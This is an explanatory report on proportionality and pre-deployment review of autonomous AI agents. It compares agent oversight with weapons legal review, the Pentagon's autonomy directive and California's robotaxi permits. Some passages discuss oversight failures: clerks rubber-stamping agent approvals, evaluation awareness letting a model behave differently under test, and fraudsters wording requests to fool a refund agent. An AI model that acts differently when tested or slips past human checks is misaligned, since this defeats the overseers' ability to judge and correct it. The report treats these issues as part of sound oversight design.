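# Proportionality and review before deployment for autonomous AI agents

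## What is reviewed, and what proportionality requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and acting through tools, accounts or machines. Companies use agents to write software, order goods, answer customers and move money, often without anyone approving each step. Governments already review some products before use. Many states check new weapons against the law of war, medicines agencies study the evidence on a drug before it goes on sale, and several jurisdictions require permits for driverless cars. Some researchers and legislators want similar reviews for agents.

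Review before deployment is an examination of a system, required or optional, by someone other than its builders before it goes into use. Agents are awkward to review because two that run on the same underlying AI may do very different things, such as sorting one person's email or moving a company's money. Much of the debate about review is therefore about proportionality: which agents should be reviewed, how much, and at what point the burden of review outweighs the harm it prevents.

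### The agent and the model beneath it

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the customer's photograph against the returns policy, refunds $50 to the customer's card and writes a reply. Nobody at the shop specified that sequence. The agent may ask the next customer for a second photograph, or check the courier's record first.

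The model is the part of the agent that reads and reasons, a trained AI on which developers can build many different agents. The shop almost certainly did not make it. A developer trained it and rents out access, and the same model may be helping students with essays at the same time. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should pay when agents cause harm, uses the term "scaffolding" for the software that connects a model to outside tools and coordinates its use of them. The shop's scaffolding includes the link to the order database, the access to the payment account and any spending limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models, operates in an environment and takes actions there.

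*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study by lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, examines why this troubles regulators. It distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The shop sets the goal of settling valid claims but cannot list in advance all the ways the agent may pursue it. Knowledge is also divided among the developer, the shop and sometimes a software firm that has adapted the model for retail. The developer knows the model's common failures but not what the shop will do with it. The shop understands its own business but may not know about the failures. A reviewer who questions only one of the three gets a partial account.

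### Permissions, reversibility, scale and supervision

If the shop lets the model draft replies that a clerk reads and sends, a bad draft wastes a minute of the clerk's time. If the shop connects the same model to its payment account, the same mistake costs 50 dollars. If the model can also pay suppliers, the mistake may send 100,000 dollars to the wrong company. The danger depends on what the agent has permission to touch, whether anyone can undo what it does, how many times it acts, and how closely a person watches.

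Feng and colleagues distinguish agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, from autonomy, the extent to which designers intend the agent to operate without its user. The two vary independently. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping to consult its user. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a very capable model can be used in an agent that must ask before every step. They define five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

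| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the claim and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk's opinion on doubtful claims |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or a payment needs sign-off |
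| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every claim; the clerk can read the log and switch it off |

Other scales exist, but their levels do not correspond, so "Level 3" means little unless the scale is named. Interface borrows its five levels from British law on driverless cars and ties them to liability, so that responsibility moves from user to developer as the user's control shrinks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes a scale that starts from the number of tasks a system can automate. According to the compendium, most agents are not fully autonomous.

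The approver and observer roles differ less than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent that needs only a simple click to proceed is about as risky as one that needs no click, and they worry that users will approve without reading. Reed and colleagues see the same risk even where the AI only recommends and a human formally decides. An agent's real level of autonomy therefore depends partly on how carefully a particular person reads before approving on a given day, which cannot be determined by examining the software.

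### Five questions about any review

Any review can be described by who carries it out (such as a committee, regulator, institute or auditor), when it happens, what standard the reviewing body applies, what power that body has, and what happens after approval when the system or its use changes. The body may only be able to advise, or it may be able to attach conditions or refuse approval. The strictest arrangement is prior approval, under which nobody may use the system until the reviewing body says yes.

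Feng and colleagues, for example, propose "autonomy certificates", each of which would set the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. A third party, perhaps a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue them after testing a working copy of the agent that the developer supplies privately. Certification would require an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The autonomy case only has to show that the agent acts at the claimed level and no higher, so a careless agent could earn a certificate if it reliably asked permission. The issuing body could withhold the certificate and ask for a revised agent, but anyone could still run the agent unless a law or a customer required a certificate.

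Their proposal is demanding about what follows approval, because a new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer must then apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. For the shop, this could mean a new application when it connects the agent to a second payment system or rewrites the instructions, or when the developer replaces the underlying model.

Internal deployment means use of a system inside the company that made it, including in tests and training, before any release to outsiders. With many products, most of the danger at that stage stays inside the company, but an agent with live credentials can cause harm outside it. If the shop pilots its agent for two weeks on real claims, real money moves. If the model's developer tests agents on machines with an internet connection, those agents may reach other people's systems. A review that the law ties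 to release comes after both the pilot and the tests. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, recognizes that ethical questions arise at every stage of a system's life, from research and design through use to termination. That includes internal deployment, but states apply the recommendation voluntarily.

### Proportionality as a test of justification

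Lawyers use "proportionality" in several ways. In the law of war, it concerns expected civilian harm and military advantage. In debates about agents, it can mean either a test of whether a measure is justified or a rule for deciding how much scrutiny something gets, and people often confuse the two.

The proportionality test comes from constitutional and human rights law. In *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, a lecture he gave as president of the UK Supreme Court, Lord Reed (2026) traces the general idea to Aristotle and the legal standard to the Enlightenment, when writers began to argue that a state may restrict natural liberty only as far as necessary. German administrative law developed this into a structured test, which the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights adopted. The four-part version used by British judges comes from the Canadian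 case *R v Oakes* (1986). The UK Supreme Court adopted it in 2013 in a dispute over the government's exclusion of an Iranian bank from London's financial markets.

The four questions are whether the aim is legitimate and important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a less harmful measure would do, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a sanctions case, the UK Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that the questions are logically separate but overlap in practice, because the same facts bear on more than one.

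The search for a less harmful option can go too far. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) cites the American judge Harry Blackmun's complaint that a judge with very little imagination could think of something slightly less drastic in almost any situation. British courts therefore count an alternative only if it would not unacceptably compromise the measure's aim. The same limit is useful for AI agents, because somebody can always suggest one more confirmation step.

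Lord Reed cites the Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin, who pointed out that the earlier steps are all anchored in the measure's purpose, and that only in the final weighing of benefits and harms does a court take full account of how badly the measure hurts people. Suppose the shop wants its agent to read every customer's private messages to catch refund fraud. The aim is legitimate, the reading might well catch fraud, and perhaps nothing milder would catch as much. The intrusion would still be grossly out of proportion to the few thousand dollars saved.

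Courts apply this test to states, so it does not directly cover a shop. UNESCO extended the idea to the use of AI in general, under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm". Under this principle, nothing done in an AI system's life cycle should exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Those who choose to use AI should be able to justify that choice and their choice of method. The method must be proportional to the aim, must not violate human rights, and must suit its context and rest on rigorous science. This test is vaguer than the courts' and has no separate step for weighing harms against benefits. But it includes a rule that matters a great deal for agents, that "final human determination should apply" where a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life and death are at stake.

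### Proportionality as risk tiering

The other meaning of proportionality is risk tiering, in which scrutiny increases with the likely harm, as in the risk classes of the EU's AI Act. Tiering does not settle whether a use is justified. An agent that told customers with valid claims that they had none would fail the four questions at once, even if it handled only five-dollar claims and sat in the lowest tier.

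*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data, and its "blast radius" (how far a mistake spreads). A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does the highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale. Low-tier agents need documentation, basic human oversight and activity logs. The middle tier adds controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the top tier includes validation by an outside party. The organisation should reassess the agent when its capabilities, tools or setting change.

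Liu and colleagues adopted the single-3 rule so that an average could not hide one grave risk. They still use an average to separate the low tier from the medium one, but under their stated rules it never changes a result, because an agent with all 1s is low and any 2 makes it medium. An agent's tier therefore always matches its worst score. This caution is defensible, but it has an odd effect on the shop. Authority to execute transactions in full scores 3, as does a public-facing blast radius, so an agent that can refund a customer 50 dollars would probably land in the same tier as one that can wire 100,000.

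### Turning the test on the regulator

A rule that forces companies to submit to review also restricts people, so it has to pass the proportionality test too. EU law requires this. Under the Treaty on European Union, EU action may not exceed what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives, and the Court of Justice held in a 1990 case about agricultural hormones that when several measures are appropriate, an authority must choose the least onerous.

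Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply proportionality to the evaluations that the EU can require of companies with the most advanced models. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on these models, but they write in a personal capacity. They consider an evaluation suitable if it yields enough information about the risk in question, which requires it to be realistic, sensitive to differences in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it yields, taking into account the company's size and capacity.

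One example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, gives the model the specific pieces of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to the conditions of professional security work and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, more realistically, and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could satisfy the proportionality test by requiring HonestCyberEval first and the others only if its results leave doubt.

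The weak point is the inference from failure, which assumes that a model that fails an easy test lacks the ability. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make test behaviour a poor guide, and a simplified exercise may be easier to recognise than a realistic one. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet has an agreed method for weighing information against burden, so the final choice remains a matter of judgement.

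### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose the shop has become a marketplace, and its agent now refunds customers and transfers large sums to the merchants who sell on the site. All the figures below are invented.

| | Refunds | Large transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a month | 20,000 | 200 |
| Size of each | 50 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Share that go wrong | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Expected errors a month | 40 | 0.4 |
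| Expected loss a month | 2,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars |
| Human time to approve all, at ten minutes each | about 3,333 hours | about 33 hours |

The aim, paying people what the company owes them, is legitimate for both jobs, and the agent achieves it 99.8% of the time. The jobs differ in whether a less harmful alternative would be enough. If an hour of a clerk's time costs 60 dollars, having clerks approve every refund would cost 200,000 dollars a month, occupy about twenty full-time staff and make customers wait, while saving at most 2,000 dollars. A daily cap on total payouts and a weekly check of a random sample would provide most of the benefit at very little cost. The final weighing depends on who bears the loss. The company bears the cost of overpayments, but wrongful refusals would leave some forty customers a month short 50 dollars each, and the company would owe them an easy way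 to reach a person.

For the large transfers, approval costs about 2,000 dollars a month against an expected loss of 40,000, so it pays for itself if the approver catches more than one error in twenty. Leaving the agent to make these transfers alone fails the test, because a less harmful arrangement is available at trivial cost. UNESCO's principle also supports approval, since money sent to the wrong account can be hard to recover. These figures support a limit or approval that applies when an agent is about to do something consequential, however thoroughly anyone examined the agent beforehand.

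Approving transfers is harder than it looks because errors are rare. At this error rate one transfer in 500 is wrong, so a clerk sees on average about 83 hours of correct requests for each bad one. This encourages the rubber-stamping that Reed and colleagues describe, and a sensible company would occasionally insert a fake request to check whether clerks notice.

Tiering gives the same answer if the company assigns tiers to actions rather than to the whole agent. Both jobs run on one model with the same error rate, so the twentyfold gap in expected loss comes entirely from the number and size of the payments. A single tier for the agent would put too many controls on the refunds or too few on the transfers. Requiring human approval for payments above, say, 10,000 dollars and reviewing a sample of those below fits the harm better.

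A review before deployment could still check whether the agent's error rate on transfers is really below 0.2%. To be 95% confident that it is, a tester needs roughly 1,500 transfers in a row without a mistake. The company takes seven and a half months to make that many, so the tester will have to simulate them, which again raises the problem of evaluation awareness. The expected loss also assumes that errors are independent. A bad update, or a fraudster who finds wording that fools the agent, could cause thousands of wrong refunds at once, and up to a million dollars a month passes through refunds. The daily cap guards against this, and an outside reviewer could usefully check that the cap holds.

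If the regulator required prior approval for every payment agent, with a 30,000-dollar outside review repeated after each major change, four times a year, the reviews would cost 120,000 dollars a year for each agent. For an agent that only makes refunds, they would prevent at most 24,000 dollars of expected loss. For transfers, unsupervised errors would cost 480,000 dollars a year, but if human approval catches nine errors in ten, only 48,000 dollars of that loss remains, which is less than the reviews would cost. The regulator could use a milder measure, requiring a person to approve any transfer above a threshold and allowing inspectors to read the logs. Such a rule would fit some cases badly, but Lord Reed notes that a general rule can be proportionate even if it produces individual hard cases.

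The regulator's case for outside review also depends on whose money is at risk. A company that risks only its own money has good reason to be careful without a law. The case is stronger when merchants or customers bear the losses, and stronger still when ten thousand shops run agents on one model, because a single flaw could then affect all of them. Reviewing the model once would cost far less than reviewing ten thousand agents, but it would not cover the permissions and limits that each shop had set.

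## Legal review of autonomous weapons

The legal review of weapons is the oldest formal review that covers autonomous systems. More than 170 states have accepted a duty to carry it out by joining Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of people in war. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

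### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review a weapon begins while it is still a proposal and lasts until the decision to issue it to troops. A state that buys a weapon abroad must make its own determination, even if the seller's lawyers have cleared it. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They assume normal, expected use, because a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. They may find a weapon lawful only under certain conditions, for instance against warships on the open sea but not near a port.

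Article 36 does not specify a reviewing body or procedure, or require states to publish their findings. Few states are known to have standing review procedures. Sweden and the United States began their reviews in 1974, before the protocol existed, and Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom also have standing procedures. Others may review weapons without publicizing it, and many states buy few new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol and conducts its reviews under its own policy.

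### Proportionality in the law of war

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. This rule applies to one attack at a time, unlike the four-question test that courts use for government measures.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a road. At three in the morning, planners expect the missile to damage an empty warehouse next door. At noon, when there is a market on the road, they expect it to kill forty civilians. The night attack is lawful, and the noon attack very probably is not. If the depot is about to supply an offensive, destroying it brings a greater military advantage, which can justify more expected civilian harm. The law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Legality depends on what the commander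 could reasonably expect when deciding, not on how the attack turned out.

A lawyer who reviews a missile years before its use cannot know whether it will be fired near a market. The lawyer can only assess whether the weapon can be used lawfully, and under what conditions. Test results do not remove this limit, because the number of mistakes a weapon makes depends on where it is used. For example, if a drone's software mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a rocket launcher, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 over a desert where ten civilian trucks pass, and ten beside a motorway with 1,000.

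Autonomy makes proportionality harder to judge, because the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The commander must weigh harm and advantage at launch, for strikes that might happen anywhere in the search area over, say, the next two hours. The wider the area and the longer the search, the less reliable that judgment is. A reviewer can therefore usefully check the limits on both in advance.

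### The Pentagon's two approvals

In 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which added a policy review to its existing legal reviews. It reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The core stayed the same, according to the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, although a writer in Lawfare found that many people believe it does, even inside the department.

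The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person picks the particular targets, and software may track them and steer the weapon. A missile that homes in on a tank formation chosen by a pilot is semi-autonomous. A drone that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a selected target.

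Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A person does not have to approve each shot. On the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, the human could be just an observer.

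Autonomous weapons need senior review, with three exemptions. The first covers weapons that defend bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it would qualify. The second covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels from objects in the same way. The third covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review, but all of these weapons still need an ordinary legal review.

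Every other autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development, and again from three officials before fielding. Fielding means operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
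| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Equipment, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly |
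| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The criteria explain why officials review a weapon twice. Before development they have only a design and plans, but changes are still cheap. When they review it again before fielding they have evidence, but by then the department has spent most of the money and refusing is much harder. Formal development starts fairly late, after a preliminary design review or, for the largest programmes, at a set milestone in the buying process, so a prototype may already exist when officials receive the first request.

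If the officials do not approve, the department may not develop or field the weapon. Under the standard they apply, the design must keep engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and a weapon that cannot do so must break off or ask the operator for more input. The design must also minimise failure, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive does not put a number on "acceptable".

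A weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially after approval. Smaller changes lead to more testing.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause sets no time limit. A waiver does not remove the armed services' separate duty to obtain a legal review, so a lawyer should still review the weapon. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group that tracks AI laws and bills, would require the department to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver, explaining the reasons for the waiver and how long it is expected to last.

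### Pressure for speed in 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews of it afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The memorandum calls for testing and for controllable systems, but it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

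NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of the US military's targeting doctrine. The revision foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor, and raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts may be accurate, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

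A memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how the push for speed changes a review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers should issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department issued a corrected copy by 10 November.

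There is a proportionality argument for the new ten-day limit on legal review. An enemy drone can kill soldiers while a weapon is awaiting review, and under the memorandum, commanders should weigh that delay as a risk. But many counter-drone weapons guard bases under an operator's supervision and would therefore be exempt from the senior review, leaving the legal review as the main check on their lawfulness.

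### The dispute over a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. Before its review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

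The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited the 163 states that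 had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument, a broader demand than binding rules on a short timetable.

Supporters of a treaty argue that review by each state is too weak for weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and warns that without a ban, weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the US directive an inadequate response and objects that outsiders cannot tell who decides whether a weapon needs review.

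Those who think existing law suffices argue that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, which campaigners accept. An indiscriminate weapon is illegal however it chooses its targets, and a commander who launches a disproportionate attack breaks the law whether or not software picked the moment. On this view, a new ban could outlaw weapons that spare civilians. The White House memorandum claims that AI can enable precise operations that minimise civilian harm. It also accuses competitors of using autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, which suggests that Washington expects little from rivals' promises. A ban would also be hard to draft because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

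Part of this disagreement is about evidence. Few states publish how they review autonomous weapons and what conditions they impose, so it is hard for others to judge whether existing law works. This weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Even perfect reviews would not answer the objection to machines that target people, because it rests on the view that a human should make that decision, however accurate the software.

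### Applying weapons review to AI agents

Several features of the Pentagon's procedure would suit AI agents. The first approval comes before formal development, when a company could still decide that an agent should propose payments rather than make them. Three named officials from different offices have to agree, so responsibility for a bad decision is easy to trace. At the second approval, reviewers check whether the promises made at the first were kept. Certain changes also reopen a review. For the marketplace's payment agent, the equivalents would be a new model, task, country, class of payees or kind of fraud.

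The definition of fielding fits AI agents poorly. It excludes tests and experiments, so they do not require the second approval. This is reasonable for weapons tested on a firing range with nobody downrange. But agents can do harm outside the company while still in testing, so their second review would have to come before any test with live access.

Secrecy is a more serious weakness. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, seven years after the review process began. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a defence official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps reviews took place in private. Outsiders cannot tell, so they cannot learn how often officials refuse approval or what "acceptable" has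 meant in practice. Armed forces have a reason to hide a weapon's limits from an enemy, but a company that sells a shopping agent has a much weaker reason for secrecy, and a public register of approvals would reveal little sensitive information.

The department also reviews weapons that it wants to use. A contractor usually builds them, but every signatory works for the department, and the working group that advises the signatories consists entirely of federal employees and serving officers. The department has strong reasons to prevent a weapon from hitting its own troops but weaker reasons to protect foreign civilians. AI companies such as OpenAI face some of the same conflict of interest when they review their own agents, and they also build the agents.

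The directive provides for monitoring, retesting and new reviews to deal with changes after approval, but it was written for systems that change slowly. If a developer updates its model every month, three senior officials would have to decide twelve times a year whether the new version differs "substantially" from the old one, or leave that judgment to the team that wants the update. The White House memorandum partly addresses this problem by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. A large business could write the same term into its contract with a model developer, but a small shop that rents access to a model probably could not.

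Weapons review is least suited to general-purpose agents, because it depends on an intended use. Article 36 reviewers assume normal use, and the directive's exemptions depend on how the department intends to employ a weapon. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. An agent that summarises intelligence reports in the morning and ranks possible targets in the afternoon may never count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close part of the gap, but someone would still have to notice when an agent deployed for office work began to be used for targeting.

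Reviewers could approve an AI agent for one job at a time and require a new approval before it moves, for example, from summarising reports to ranking targets. The Pentagon has instead been pushing its suppliers towards open-ended use. Early in 2026 it adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against it. "Any lawful use" gives reviewers no particular use to examine, and whether an attack is lawful depends on circumstances that nobody knows until the day it happens.

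## Permits for driverless cars

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for permission to drive on particular roads, at particular hours and in particular weather, so the reviewers have something definite to examine. It also needs permission before it tests on public roads, because even a test there puts strangers at risk. The Pentagon's second approval, by contrast, does not cover tests.

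### California's stages

California's current rules date from 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver behind the wheel, then with nobody in the driver's seat, before it can apply for deployment, which means operation outside a testing programme. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules do not change the commission's requirements.

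| Permit | What an ordinary car's maker must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trials in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads; ability to pay $5 million in damages; a safety case | No fares |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver; a link to remote staff; a plan for police and firefighters | No fares |
| Deployment | 50,000 more miles without a driver; a year of crash and hard-braking records; an updated safety case | Approved roads and conditions only |
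| Passenger service | A DMV permit; a plan for passengers' safety | Terms set by the commission |

California requires more test miles for riskier vehicles. Heavy trucks, which the state had previously barred, need 500,000 miles at each testing stage. Vehicles limited to low speeds need 10,000, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. According to Inside Global Tech, a law blog, a truck maker must therefore log at least a million miles before driverless deployment, 200,000 of them in California.

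California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to show that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. It must cover faulty parts, dangers that arise when every part works as designed, the AI itself, cyber-attacks and daily operations. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "unreasonable". California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the risk is acceptable. The department may consult outside experts, but the company does the test driving, writes the safety case and certifies much of the rest.

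The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions on the permit. This control applies while the car is driving, whenever it reaches the edge of its permitted area, however well it performed in testing. Emergency officials can add a temporary boundary, for instance around a fire, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area.

### After the permit

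A testing permit expires after two years, but a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A company needs new approval for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, type of road, area, vehicle model or timetable, an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed, and the removal of a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog. The company must then update its safety case and, for an ordinary car, drive another 25,000 test miles.

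The list does not include new driving software. As far as these seven changes go, a company could replace the program that drives the car and keep its permit, as long as it adds no undisclosed functions. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms reopens the review. California has a good reason for its choice, since companies must issue updates that improve safety and a slow approval would delay them. But the system on the road a year after approval may differ a great deal from the one that drove the test miles.

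Companies testing autonomous cars send the DMV their federal crash reports. Each month they also report the miles they drove, the system failures that made a test driver take over, and the times a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane. They report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, defined as braking that slows a car by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Cars brake hard far more often than they crash, so these records can reveal a problem earlier.

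Once its cars are in service, a company must send the DMV any safety-defect report on the day it files the report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It must also answer the DMV's questions about incidents. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others.

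The DMV can restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit, by reducing the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a person in the car again. A suspension normally requires 30 days' notice, but the department may suspend a deployment permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the suspension stays in force in the meantime.

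### The Cruise suspension

By the summer of 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had obtained all of these permissions under the earlier rules. In August the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

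On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said that it had seen only video up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection and had not described the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that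 it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

On 24 October 2023, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension effectively moved it back to the first stage. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

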